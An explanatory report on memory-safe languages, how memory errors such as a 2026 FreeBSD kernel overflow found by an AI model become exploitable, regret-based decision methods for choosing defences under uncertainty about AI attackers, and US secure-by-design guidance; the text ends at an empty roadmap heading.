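# Memory-safe languages and secure-by-design software as protection that pays off with or without AI attackers

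## Memory safety and how its failure lets attackers in

A program is memory-safe if it accesses only memory it is allowed to use, and only while that memory is valid. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Go, Java, Swift and Python, enforce this by default, while C and C++ leave it to the programmer. Most operating systems and web browsers are written largely in C and C++, and attackers have exploited the resulting mistakes for decades. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) report in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that memory errors have accounted for around two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in every major body of systems software for more than twenty years.

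Governments and large companies have pressed software makers to switch to memory-safe languages because of ordinary crime and espionage. They usually present the switch as part of secure by design, the principle that software makers rather than their customers should be mainly responsible for preventing vulnerabilities. AI systems can now find and exploit such flaws cheaply. Whether the same measures also protect against AI attackers depends on what a memory error lets an attacker do and what a memory-safe language prevents.

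A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. Many bugs, such as one that garbles a date, are not vulnerabilities because they give an attacker nothing to use. Publicly recorded vulnerabilities get a CVE number (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), made up of a year and a serial number. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. An exploit is the input or code an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability.

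### Staying within bounds

To a running program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. The number of a byte is its address, and a pointer is a variable that holds an address. A program's lists, counters and pieces of text sit side by side in this row, and nothing in the bytes themselves marks where one item stops and the next begins. Spatial memory safety, as *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), an evaluation of a protective processor design, defines it, means that a program never uses a pointer to reach outside the object the pointer belongs to. These lines of C can break that rule:

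```c
int marks[10];            /* ten numbers, at positions 0 to 9 */

int get_mark(int i) {
    return marks[i];      /* nothing compares i with 10 */
}
```

To evaluate `marks[i]`, a C program takes the address where the list starts, adds `i` times the size of one element, and fetches whatever is there. If `i` is 10, it fetches the bytes just past the end of the list, and if `i` is −1, the bytes just before the start. The computer scientist van Oorschot (2023) explains in *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* that C does no bounds checking on reads or writes. The C specification calls the outcome of an out-of-bounds access "undefined behavior", which means the language doesn't define what happens next. In practice, CSET's *Memory Safety* notes, the result depends heavily on the compiler, the hardware and the environment the code runs in.

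*What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a post by Alex Gaynor, uses the example of a service that stores to-do lists for many people. If a program looks for the eleventh item of a ten-item list, it may find the first item of another user's list. Reading that item leaks the other user's data, and writing to it changes their list. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was a reading error of this kind. One function failed to check its bounds, so anyone who sent a specially crafted request could get back server memory that should have stayed private.

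The same function in a memory-safe language cannot reach the neighbouring bytes. Java throws an exception, an error that the program can catch and handle. Van Oorschot's companion article on Java and Rust (2023), also called *Memory Errors and Memory Safety*, describes two ways to look up an element in Rust. Plain indexing with a bad position causes a "panic", which normally ends the program. The method `marks.get(i)` returns the value `None` instead, and the programmer has to write code for that case.

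### Not using memory after its release

Programs also use memory temporarily. In C, `malloc` allocates a block of bytes and `free` returns it to a common pool. The next call to `malloc` may give the same bytes to a different part of the program, while the old pointer still holds their address. Programmers call this a dangling pointer, and temporal memory safety means that a program never uses one.

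```c
char *note = malloc(100);   /* take 100 bytes */
free(note);                 /* hand them back */
char *key = malloc(100);    /* may receive the very same bytes */
note[0] = 'x';              /* use after free: may now alter key */
```

If an attacker can influence what goes into the reused block, the program will treat the attacker's bytes as the old object, with the same level of trust. A related mistake, the double free, returns the same block to the memory pool twice, which can corrupt the records used to manage the pool.

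The error is easy to see in four adjacent lines, but in real software the release and the later use may be in different files, and they may happen in the wrong order only when two users do something at nearly the same instant. Rebert and Kern (2024) say in *Secure by Design*, an account of Google's experience, that these bugs have been hard to eliminate partly because a programmer often has to reason about the whole program to know how long an object lives.

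Java programmers have no `free` to call, so the situation does not arise. Rust does let a programmer release memory early, but the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) refuses to build a program that uses the value afterwards:

```rust
let note = String::from("buy milk");
drop(note);                 // hand the memory back
println!("{}", note);       // compile error: note no longer owns a value
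```

Experts agree that bounds and lifetimes are the core of memory safety, but disagree about what else it includes. Van Oorschot puts spatial and temporal errors at the first of four levels, then adds uninitialised memory (reading a variable before it is set, which can reveal data left from an earlier use), memory leaks and data races, in which two threads of a program touch the same data without coordination. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency, also counts leaks and races as memory issues. Rebert and Kern leave data races out of their strict definition. They point out that Java does not prevent races, but a race in Java cannot corrupt memory. Their narrower definition seems more useful for security because it is based on what an attacker can gain.

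### FreeBSD's overflow: 400 bytes into 96

FreeBSD is a free operating system, common on servers. On 26 March 2026, its developers published a fix for CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that an AI model had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report their discovery of the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* and put its age at 17 years. Every supported version of the system had the flaw, according to FreeBSD's advisory (2026).

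The error lay in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has authority over everything else on the machine. One part of the kernel handles requests to the NFS file server, through which computers share files over a network, and it checks a signature on each incoming packet. To do so it copied a piece of the packet into a buffer, a fixed block of working memory 128 bytes long. Header fields took up the first 32 bytes, which left 96. An earlier check let through pieces of up to 400 bytes. The sum is short:

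128 − 32 = 96 bytes of room

400 − 96 = 304 bytes of possible overflow

The code checked the data's length against a general limit for fields of that type, but not against the space left in this particular buffer. The small fix that FreeBSD developer markj (2026) describes in *rpcsec_gss* adds a check, each time the routine runs, that the copy will fit.

The 304 stray bytes could give an attacker control of the machine because the buffer sat on the stack, where a program keeps working data for each function in progress. The stack also holds each function's return address, the place in the code where the processor continues once the function finishes. On common processors, the return address lies a little beyond the function's buffers, in the direction an overflow runs, so an attacker who writes far enough replaces it with an address of their own choosing. When the function ends, the processor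 goes to that address, and the attacker decides which instructions run next. In an ordinary program, the operating system would still limit the damage. Here the function belonged to the kernel, which has no layer above it to do so, and Carlini and colleagues report that the flaw allowed complete control of the server.

Compilers can guard against this by placing a known value, a "stack canary", between the buffers and the return address and stopping the program if the value changes. FreeBSD built its kernel with a setting that added canaries only to functions containing arrays of characters. The programmer had declared this buffer as an array of 32-bit integers, so the compiler did not add a canary, which would probably have blocked the attack.

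FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker had to log in. The developers wrote that a client could trigger the overflow without logging in, but a paragraph later they wrote that the attacker had to be an "authenticated user". Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker as unauthenticated, as does markj, and this fits the mechanism better.

The attack surface of a system is the set of parts that an attacker can reach and supply with input. In this case it was narrow, because a kernel that had not loaded the affected module was not vulnerable, even if the faulty code was on its disk. How much a bug matters to security depends on who can get data to the code that contains it, which is why code that reads network packets, web pages, images and video attracts so much attention.

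If the developers had written the routine in safe Rust, a bounds check would have stopped the copy. An attacker might still have crashed the server, perhaps repeatedly, but a crash would not have given them control of the machine or access to its files. Rebert and Kern describe run-time checks as eliminating vulnerabilities, but they also note that someone must still fix the bug and that denial of service remains possible.

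One flaw was enough in FreeBSD partly because the defences around it were weak. More often, a single vulnerability lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or write a small amount of the kernel's memory. Many operating systems also randomise the kernel's location each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can write to memory needs a second flaw that reveals where to write. Browsers run web pages' code inside a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges, and escaping it requires another flaw. Security researchers call a series of flaws used together in this way an exploit chain.

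### How languages rule these errors out, and at what price

Before a program accesses an element of a list, a bounds check compares the requested position with the list's length, which the language stores with the list. The compiler omits the check where it can prove that the position is valid, as in a simple loop from the first element to the last.

Sources disagree about how much memory safety slows programs. NSA speaks of "considerable performance overhead" from checking every array access that might be out of bounds, while Rebert and Kern describe Rust's overheads as minimal. They mention the internet company Cloudflare, whose Rust web proxy runs faster than NGINX, the C program it used before. That is one company's report on its own product, and a new design may explain part of the gain, but it does show that safe code need not be slow. NSA also notes that a careful C programmer writes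 similar checks by hand, which slow the program by a similar amount. This narrows the disagreement, because some of C's speed advantage comes from leaving out checks that should be there. In the FreeBSD routine, leaving out the check saved one comparison per packet.

The older remedy for errors of time is garbage collection. A Java program accesses objects through references rather than memory addresses, and it cannot do arithmetic on those references or release an object itself. The garbage collector, part of the language's runtime (the supporting software that runs alongside the program), periodically works out which objects the program can still reach and reclaims the rest. Dangling pointers cannot occur because the collector never reclaims an object the program can still reach.

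The garbage collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it may interrupt the program at times the programmer cannot predict. Van Oorschot considers basic forms of garbage collection unsuitable for software that must meet strict deadlines. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency published with NSA and partner agencies abroad, calls the impact negligible on modern hardware but still real on small embedded devices. A pause of a few milliseconds does not matter on a shopping site, but a network driver may lose data if the pause keeps it from emptying the card's buffer before the next packet arrives.

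Rust avoids the need for a garbage collector by determining how long most values live before the program runs. Every value has exactly one owner at a time. The compiler inserts code to free the value's memory when its owner goes out of scope, typically at the end of a function, so the programmer cannot forget to free it or free it twice. Assigning a text string to a second variable or passing it to a function moves ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use of the original variable.

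Moving everything would be tiresome, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference. At any moment a value may have several references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but never both. The restriction looks fussy until one sees what it catches:

```rust
let mut marks = vec![7, 8, 9];
let first = &marks[0];      // borrow the first element
marks.push(10);             // may move the whole list to a bigger block
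println!("{}", first);      // would read the old, released block
```

If the list has no room for a fourth element, the program copies it to a larger block of memory and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. C++ accepts the equivalent program, which may work for years until the list happens to move. Rust's compiler reports an error at `push`, because the line changes the list while `first` still borrows from it. The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that catches this, adds no code to the finished program and does not slow it down.

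Memory safety takes programmers more effort and limits how they can write code. NSA warns that with the strictest languages, it can take considerable work just to get a program to compile. Some ordinary structures, such as a list in which each item points to both the next and the previous one, are hard to build under the rule that each piece of data has a single owner, so programmers either redesign them or use run-time bookkeeping. Rust also does bounds checks at run time, because a compiler can't determine in advance which position a user will ask for.

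Memory safety does not prevent arithmetic errors. A calculation in Rust can still overflow, and in release builds the result wraps around by default to the other end of the number's range. If a program then uses that result as an array index, C goes straight to the wrong memory, while a safe language first checks that the index is within the array's bounds.

### Why operating systems and browsers use C and C++

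When programmers wrote the foundations of today's systems, the available memory-safe languages could not meet the requirements. An operating system has to place data at exact memory addresses to communicate with hardware devices, and it has to respond on time. C, which dates from the early 1970s, gives programmers direct access to addresses and adds very little overhead. Browser makers chose C++ for similar reasons, because a browser must lay out pages, decode video and run other people's programs without noticeable delay.

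Rust offers comparable control without a garbage collector, but its first stable release came only in 2015, when most of that code already existed. The Linux kernel added support for Rust in version 6.1, which Linus Torvalds, the project's leader, approved in late 2022. Rebert and Kern report that Google alone has hundreds of millions of lines of C++ in active use. Watson and colleagues write that there are billions of lines of C and C++ worldwide, and that replacing all of them is probably impossible.

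Memory-safe languages often rest on this older code. Watson and colleagues point out that the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python are in many cases written in C or C++. The problem is most serious in browsers. Web page scripts are written in JavaScript, which is memory-safe, but the engine that runs them is usually written in a language that isn't, and anyone who can lure a visitor to a page can make that engine run any script they choose.

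### Unsafe code

Memory-safe languages let programmers bypass their safety rules. Rust has the `unsafe` keyword, Java has the `sun.misc.Unsafe` class and an interface for calling C code, and Python has the `ctypes` module, which can access raw memory. Unsafe code is the part of a program where the programmer, rather than the language, must guarantee memory safety.

Low-level software cannot do without some of it. Suppose that a temperature sensor places its reading at a fixed address, and a driver needs to fetch it:

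```rust
let reading = unsafe {
    core::ptr::read_volatile(0x4000_0000 as *const u32)
};
```

The Rust compiler cannot determine whether address 0x40000000 belongs to a sensor, holds a password or is unused. Only the hardware's manual specifies this, so the programmer has to vouch for it. Calls into existing C libraries raise the same problem, because the compiler cannot check what the C code will do with a pointer it receives. Inside an `unsafe` block, the ordinary rules still apply, but the programmer can use a few additional operations, chiefly following a raw pointer and calling functions marked unsafe.

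CISA tells developers to avoid the `unsafe` keyword where they can, but accepts that software that deals directly with the operating system has good reason to use it. Rebert and Kern recommend confining unsafe operations to a few components that explicitly opt in to them, having experts review those components, and giving each one an interface that the rest of the program cannot misuse. A reviewer who suspects a memory error then knows where to start looking, whereas in C the error could be anywhere in the code.

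Rebert and Kern note in a footnote to their definition that code in the safe part of a language cannot cause a memory error, provided that all the unsafe code in the program is sound. A soundness bug is a defect in a language, compiler or library that lets code marked safe break memory safety. Such bugs occur, and attackers can exploit them.

### Fuzzing and sanitizers

Developers who stay with C and C++ have good tools for finding memory errors. One is fuzzing, in which they feed a program masses of generated input, some random and some mutated from valid files, and watch for a crash. Attackers also fuzz programs until something breaks, according to the NSA, and then study the code to learn what a more carefully crafted input could achieve.

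Many memory errors cause no crash. A read one byte past the end of a list usually returns some harmless value, and the program keeps running. A sanitizer reports memory errors as they happen. The best known, AddressSanitizer, has the compiler add checks around memory accesses and surrounds objects with forbidden zones, so that even a one-byte overrun stops the program and reports the line responsible. Programs run much more slowly with these checks, so developers generally use sanitizers in testing and leave them out of the product. Fuzzing and sanitizers work best together because the sanitizer can report memory errors triggered by the fuzzer's strange inputs.

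Fuzzing can miss flaws. In 2023 attackers were exploiting a flaw in the code that decodes WebP, a common image format, before its maintainers knew of it (CVE-2023-4863). Google had fuzzed that code extensively. Rebert and Kern report that the tests had run 97.55 per cent of the relevant file without finding the flaw. High coverage doesn't rule out flaws, because a line counts as covered once any input has run it. The line `return marks[i];` is fully covered after one call with `i` equal to 3, even though another value of `i` could read outside the array. A bounds check would check `i` on every call.

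Fuzzing can also find bugs faster than developers fix them. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel, had found more than 5,000 bugs by the time Rebert and Kern wrote. Hundreds were open at any given time, many of them probably relevant to security, and the backlog had been growing since 2017.

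## What makes a security measure robust across AI scenarios

Moving a large program from C++ to a memory-safe language takes years, so whoever funds the move has to decide before knowing how much AI will change attacks. A measure is scenario-robust if it does acceptably well in every scenario considered, however likely each one is. A migration may meet one standard of "acceptably well" and fail another.

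Three scenarios show the difference. In the first, AI changes little: attackers have the new tools, but losses stay close to what ordinary crime and espionage already cause. Kevin Curran, a senior member of the engineers' association IEEE, leans toward this view, telling IEEE Transmitter (2026) that companies' everyday vulnerabilities have shifted less than the headlines suggest. In the second, AI helps both sides. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, the Center for AI Safety expects some capabilities to help mainly attackers, and others not. In the third, attackers lead for some years because exploiting flaws becomes easy before defenders have dealt with their old code. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, thinks AI may bring back a time when widespread vulnerabilities drove most incidents. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself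 off from the internet for a week because of the SQL Slammer worm.

### Dominance and regret

The figures in the table are invented. Each total is an option's cost plus the losses from attacks that still succeed, so lower is better. The rival is another use of the same money, such as faster patching. The numbers in brackets are regrets, explained below.

| Invented totals (regrets) | AI changes little | AI helps both sides | Attackers lead for some years | Largest regret |
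|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 (3) | 40 (10) | 100 (30) | 30 |
| Migrate | 14 (2) | 30 (0) | 70 (0) | 2 |
| Rival | 12 (0) | 35 (5) | 85 (15) | 15 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario that has any chance of happening. Migration dominates doing nothing because its figure is lower in all three scenarios (14 versus 15, 30 versus 40, and 70 versus 100). Savage (1972) points out in *The Foundations of Statistics* that two people who assign different probabilities will still agree about dominance, provided they agree on which events have no chance of happening. Someone who thinks AI attackers are mostly hype and someone who expects a disaster can therefore both prefer migration to doing nothing.

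Migration and the rival both dominate doing nothing, but neither dominates the other, because the rival is cheaper if AI changes little and more expensive otherwise. Both are admissible in Savage's sense, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one.

Regret gives a way to choose between them. It is the gap between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best available option would have achieved there:

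regret = option's total − lowest total in that scenario

If AI changes little, the rival has the lowest total, 12, so migration's regret is 14 − 12 = 2. If attackers lead, migration has the lowest total, 70, so the rival's regret is 85 − 70 = 15. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is migration. Savage called regret "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and likely to suggest that people always find out what they missed.

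Picking the option whose worst total is least bad may be simpler, but it ignores evidence about how likely the worst case is. Savage gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. The old one brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury that counts as a loss of 10 if it isn't. A person who cares only about limiting the worst outcome will buy the new ladder however many tests the old one passes, because only the purchase guarantees a loss of no more than 1. A security planner who followed the same rule would look only at the column where attackers lead and ignore savings in the others.

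### No-regret and low-regret

These two terms come from climate policy, where governments also have to spend money before they know how bad climate change will get. The 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines "no regrets" measures, also called "measures worth doing anyway", as those whose benefits equal or exceed their cost to society, not counting any benefit from limiting climate change. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions* mentions fixing leaks in water pipes, which saves water now and also helps in a drought.

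Migration in the table is no-regret by the IPCC's test, because it beats doing nothing even if AI changes little. It still has a regret of 2 in that scenario, because Savage compares a measure with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. A "no-regret" project can therefore be a poor use of money.

The World Bank's definition, which IUCN (2022) quotes, is stricter about the future than the IPCC's. It requires a measure to be "justified under all plausible future scenarios, including the absence of manmade climate change". A software defence that pays for itself against today's criminals but stops working once attackers use AI would pass the IPCC's test and could fail the World Bank's. The IPCC also discusses a broader definition that takes account of lock-in, where a policy that looked harmless rules out better choices later.

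The UK Climate Impacts Programme, as quoted in ClimateXChange (2023), defines a low-regret measure as one with relatively low costs and possibly large benefits, most of which come only if the climate changes as projected. Suppose that migration costs 4 units more than in the table, so that its totals are 18, 34 and 74. It now costs 3 more than doing nothing if AI changes little, and saves 6 or 26 in the other scenarios. Migration no longer dominates doing nothing, but it is low-regret by analogy with this definition. The definition sets no threshold for "relatively low", so people can still disagree about whether 3 qualifies.

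The more expensive migration still beats the rival under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 6 compared with the rival's 11. The choice is closer than before and could easily be reversed.

### Robust decision making

Savage considered minimax regret a rule of thumb. One objection, which he takes from Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice among the others. Savage compares this to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken.

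The same thing can happen with the more expensive migration. Suppose someone proposes cutting existing defences, with totals of 5, 45 and 110. The rule rejects this proposal because its largest regret is 36. But the proposal lowers the best total to 5 if AI changes little, which raises migration's regret in that scenario from 6 to 13. The rival's largest regret is still 11, so the rule now picks the rival. Savage accepts that such a switch would be absurd if the rule were presented as a way to find the best option. He defends the rule only for cases where people's probabilities are too vague to act on and the largest possible regret is tolerable.

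Robust decision making uses regret more cautiously. Lempert and Popper trace the method to their separate work on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research institute. The fullest early account is *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Lempert, Popper and their RAND colleague Bankes. It deals with what they call deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision don't agree on how the world works, how likely different futures are or what counts as a good result.

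A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of futures and under different ways of judging results. To find one, analysts use a computer to generate many plausible futures and calculate each strategy's regret in each one. They pick a promising strategy, then have the computer search for futures in which it does badly. If the search finds one, they can change the strategy, reject the future as implausible, or knowingly accept the weakness. They then repeat the process. Unlike Savage's rule, this method doesn't choose a strategy by its largest regret alone, and it gives decision-makers an explicit account of where their choice would fail.

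The RAND team also warn that any small set of scenarios is arbitrary and will miss important futures. That applies to the table above. A search for scenarios where migration does badly would soon find one in which attackers give up on memory errors and use flaws that migration leaves in place. If the totals there were 60 for doing nothing, 62 for migration at its original price and 45 for the rival, migration would no longer dominate doing nothing. Adding this scenario would also reverse the recommendation, because migration's largest regret would rise from 2 to 17 while the rival's stayed at 15.

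How regret is measured can also change which option looks better. RAND suggests sometimes dividing regret by the best result available, since falling $100 short means more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. Dividing by the lowest total in the same way, the more expensive migration's worst regret in the original three scenarios is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, and the rival's is 11 out of 74, or 15 per cent. The rival therefore has the lower worst relative regret, although migration had the lower worst absolute regret.

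Probabilities can still help. RAND recommends asking how much they would have to change to alter the conclusion. At migration's original price, a planner who uses the table's three scenarios and wants the lowest expected total would prefer the rival only if the probability that AI changes little were above 71 per cent. At the higher price, a probability above 14 per cent can be enough, if the rest falls on AI helping both sides. The 4-unit increase makes a choice that most planners could agree on depend heavily on forecasts about AI.

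RAND expects most robust strategies to be adaptive, with early steps that planners revise as they learn more. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) likewise lists reversible options and shorter planning horizons alongside no-regret measures. A software maker could, for example, write new code in a memory-safe language now and decide later how much old code to replace.

### The argument for migration

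The case for migration as protection with or without AI attackers rests on five premises:

1. Migration removes a large share of serious vulnerabilities.
2. It pays against ordinary threats alone.
3. The gain survives attackers who use AI.
4. Attackers cannot simply switch to other flaws.
5. Migration can reach enough code in time.

If migration removed few serious vulnerabilities, its totals would equal those for doing nothing plus the cost of the work. Premise 2 corresponds to comparing 14 with 15 in the table and does not depend on a forecast about AI. If Premise 2 is false and the other premises are true, migration is at best low-regret, and the argument depends on how likely the AI scenarios are.

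Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. An AI attacker might defeat the protection itself by finding mistakes in unsafe code or a soundness bug in the compiler, which would reduce the benefit. Or the protection might hold, but the attacker gets in through a logic bug, a flaw that violates the program's intended rules without any memory error, for example by letting in an unauthorised user. Evidence that Rust's bounds checks work against AI doesn't show how many logic bugs remain.

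The speed of migration matters most if attackers lead. If their lead lasts five years and migration takes fifteen, much of the old code will still be running during those five years, and migration will save well under the 30 units in the table.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that migration is better than doing nothing. A budget holder will also want to know whether it is better than the rival option.

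### Who argues from what

Governments have mostly argued for memory safety by pointing to ordinary threats. In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre rely on counts of past flaws. Memory errors made up about 70 per cent of Microsoft's CVEs from 2006 to 2018, and 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs in an analysis of Mozilla's software. Google's Project Zero team attributed 67 per cent of zero-days in 2021 to them. These counts support premise 1 without any assumption about AI. They don't show that the savings exceed the cost, so premise 2 needs separate evidence.

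MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* describes a similar argument by researcher Hamed Okhravi that starts from national security. The US Department of Defense depends on billions of lines of old C and C++, and Okhravi adds that 200 million vulnerable mobile phones would be a serious matter for the country even though they aren't military equipment.

In *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, Brooks Davis (2026) promotes CHERI, a processor design that enforces memory safety in hardware, as protection against a flaw that AI found. He considers it beyond dispute that people are finding new bugs and exploiting them quickly, but unclear whether AI has brought a radical shift.

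Others start from the AI scenario. NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarises the argument of Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, who say that AI attacks now cost less than a dollar and that guardrails and automated patching on their own cannot stop them. They recommend combining memory-safe languages with sandboxing and formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification). *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) calls for defences that will still work after the next AI model is released.

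*Memory safety is a matter of life and death*, a 2026 blog post by joshlf, a programmer on a security team, makes the most urgent version of the argument. It opens with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whose fiancée's phone was hacked in 2018, the year he was murdered. joshlf expected bug-finding agents to become widely available in the summer of 2026. He predicted that few open-source programs in memory-unsafe languages would then be safe from catastrophic exploits, and that some attackers would use those exploits to kill people. Memory-safe languages would prevent most of the vulnerabilities, typically an estimated 70 per cent, including those with the highest impact. joshlf concludes that switching is a moral imperative and that Rust must succeed, because it is the only memory-safe language already in production that is as fast as C and C++.

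The Khashoggi case was ordinary espionage, years before AI agents could find such bugs, so it supports the older argument at least as well as the new one. The AI part of the post relies mainly on premises 1 and 3, and its timetable makes premise 5 harder to defend, because a rewrite begun in the spring of 2026 could not have replaced much C or C++ by the summer. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a notice of another blog post on the Linux news site LWN, quotes the post's author as expecting a flood of serious, AI-generated vulnerability reports while the industry's shift to memory-safe software remains slow. joshlf's argument is therefore stronger for software not yet written than for the programs already exposed that summer.

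## What governments ask of software makers under secure by design

The companies that own C and C++ code mostly decide how much of it gets replaced and how soon. Governments have tried to influence them through secure by design, the policy that software makers should carry the main burden of preventing vulnerabilities. CISA launched its campaign in April 2023 with the white paper *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, and compares the campaign to the movement for safer cars that followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Agencies from Japan, Singapore and the Czech Republic also helped write the edition hosted by the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

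A company that makes office routers is practicing secure by design when it writes the code that reads incoming packets in a memory-safe language, so that an attacker can't use an overflow in that code to take control of the router. Secure by default means the router ships with protections such as a unique password, automatic updates switched on, and security logs included in the price, though it may still run C code full of memory errors.

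Patching starts only after someone has found a flaw, and a patch protects only the customers who install it. Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker, but it affects the design only if the maker expects to pay.

### Why makers, and who objects

The economic argument is that a maker can prevent a flaw once, while every customer has to deal with it separately. Take some invented numbers. A product has 20,000 business customers, and each spends two hours testing and installing an emergency update. Five such updates cost the customers:

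5 × 20,000 × 2 = 200,000 hours

Suppose the maker could have prevented all five by spending 3,000 hours rewriting one component. The rewrite would leave everyone together far better off, but the maker would save only its own time on fixes. If each fix takes 400 hours, it would save 2,000 hours and end up 1,000 hours worse off, so a maker that counts only its own hours will not do the rewrite.

Zabierek and Lord, who led CISA's campaign until 2025, blame incentives that reward speed to market over customers' safety (*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, 2026). CISA and its partner agencies also tell makers that they would benefit from moving to memory-safe languages, because memory errors are hard to diagnose and often take the most senior developers away from other work. If those savings usually exceeded the cost of migrating, makers would need much less urging.

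The result depends heavily on the number of customers. With 50 customers instead of 20,000, the five updates take them only 500 hours in total, and the rewrite is a net loss for the maker and its customers combined. The agencies accept that migration needs years of planning and significant investment, and that it is harder in industrial control systems, where fewer memory-safe languages are available and a replacement has to meet strict timing requirements.

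Small software makers have fewer products than large ones over which to spread the cost of training developers in a new language. But small firms are also among the customers least able to cope with flaws in other companies' software. CISA acknowledges that they and consumers carry a disproportionate share of the burden, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026).

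The argument is weakest for unpaid open-source developers. Most commercial products include open-source libraries, many of them written in C or C++, and the developers may be volunteers who have never sold anything to the companies that use their work. They may be able to prevent a flaw cheaply, but they have no revenue to pay for a rewrite. The agencies instead make the company that ships the library responsible for planning what to do about it. That company could pay for a rewrite, switch to another library, or put a memory-safe program in front of the old code to check its inputs.

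Another objection is that customers could prevent many break-ins by installing the fixes they already have. CISA's own review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, published in August 2026, gives this some support. According to Help Net Security, the review found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed, known vulnerabilities. CISA concludes that makers should remove whole classes of flaw instead of asking customers to keep patching faster. The finding shows that customers are not keeping up, but not that preventing the flaws would have cost less, which depends on calculations like the one above.

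### What the US documents ask

From November 2022 to June 2025, US agencies addressed software makers in six main documents. None of them legally required makers to use a memory-safe language.

| Date | Document | Main request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | NSA, *Software Memory Safety* | Consider moving from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible | Organisations that develop software |
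| December 2023 | CISA and partners, *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* | Publish a roadmap and name a senior executive to lead it | Executives of every software maker |
| February 2024 | White House cyber director, *Back to the Building Blocks* | Adopt memory-safe languages and find better ways to measure software security | Technology makers and researchers |
| May 2024 | CISA, Secure by Design pledge | Work towards seven goals and show progress within a year | Companies that choose to sign |
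| October 2024, revised January 2025 | CISA and FBI, *Product Security Bad Practices* | Avoid C and C++ for new product lines where a safe alternative is readily available, and publish roadmaps for existing products by 1 January 2026 | Makers of software for critical infrastructure, with encouragement to all others |
| June 2025 | NSA and CISA, *Memory Safe Languages* | Consider whether adoption is practical, then plan for it and begin | Software makers, especially for national security systems and critical infrastructure |

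In a 2024 report, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director described the programming language as the "highest leverage" place to reduce memory errors (White House, 2024, quoted in ITPro's *US lawmakers are pushing for a shift to memory safe programming languages*). Black's *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software* lists memory-safe hardware and formal methods among the report's other recommendations. The office also asked for better measurement of software security, which matters to the economic argument because buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one have little reason to pay more for the safe one.

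The pledge is the only one of the six in which companies made promises of their own. Its seven goals include wider use of multifactor authentication, fewer default passwords and better security patching. Under the goal closest to memory safety, signers agree to show that they are working to reduce one or more classes of vulnerability, which each company chooses for itself. A signer could therefore meet it by working on database injection without changing its C++ code. In *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge*, Klappholz describes the plans of the security firm Sophos, which include passkeys for its cloud service, a ban on default credentials and scheduled updates for its firewall. These are all useful measures that a company can take in any programming language.

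According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's original version of the pledge contained firmer commitments, and industry executives pushed back. Some companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate software security without the authority to do so.

*Product Security Bad Practices* uses the strongest language of the six. CISA and the FBI call it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ if a memory-safe language would do. They use the same word for an existing product that had no published roadmap by 1 January 2026, unless its maker had announced that support would end before 2030. TechRepublic's headline, *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*, overstates this. The date was the deadline for publishing a plan, and makers could still be running old C++ code decades later without violating the guidance if they were making a reasonable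 effort to follow their plan.

CISA (2025) calls the guidance voluntary, but Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reports that stakeholders saw it as a possible starting point for software liability. The worry is understandable, because if a government has publicly called a practice dangerous, an injured customer's lawyer can quote that statement in court as evidence that the maker was careless. CISA received 78 public comments on the first version and added context to the memory-safety section in the second (CISA, 2025).

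By June 2025 the tone was milder. NSA (2025) asks organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages are practical for their circumstances, says they need not rewrite all existing code, and sets no date in its announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* lists obstacles the two agencies acknowledge, such as gaps in tooling and the slowdown when code in one language calls code in another. The agencies recommend rewriting code in modules and point to DARPA's programme for translating C into Rust automatically. For systems that cannot switch languages, they suggest compiler hardening or processors that tag memory. They still consider memory-safe languages the most effective remedy.

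### What goes into a memory-safety roadmap

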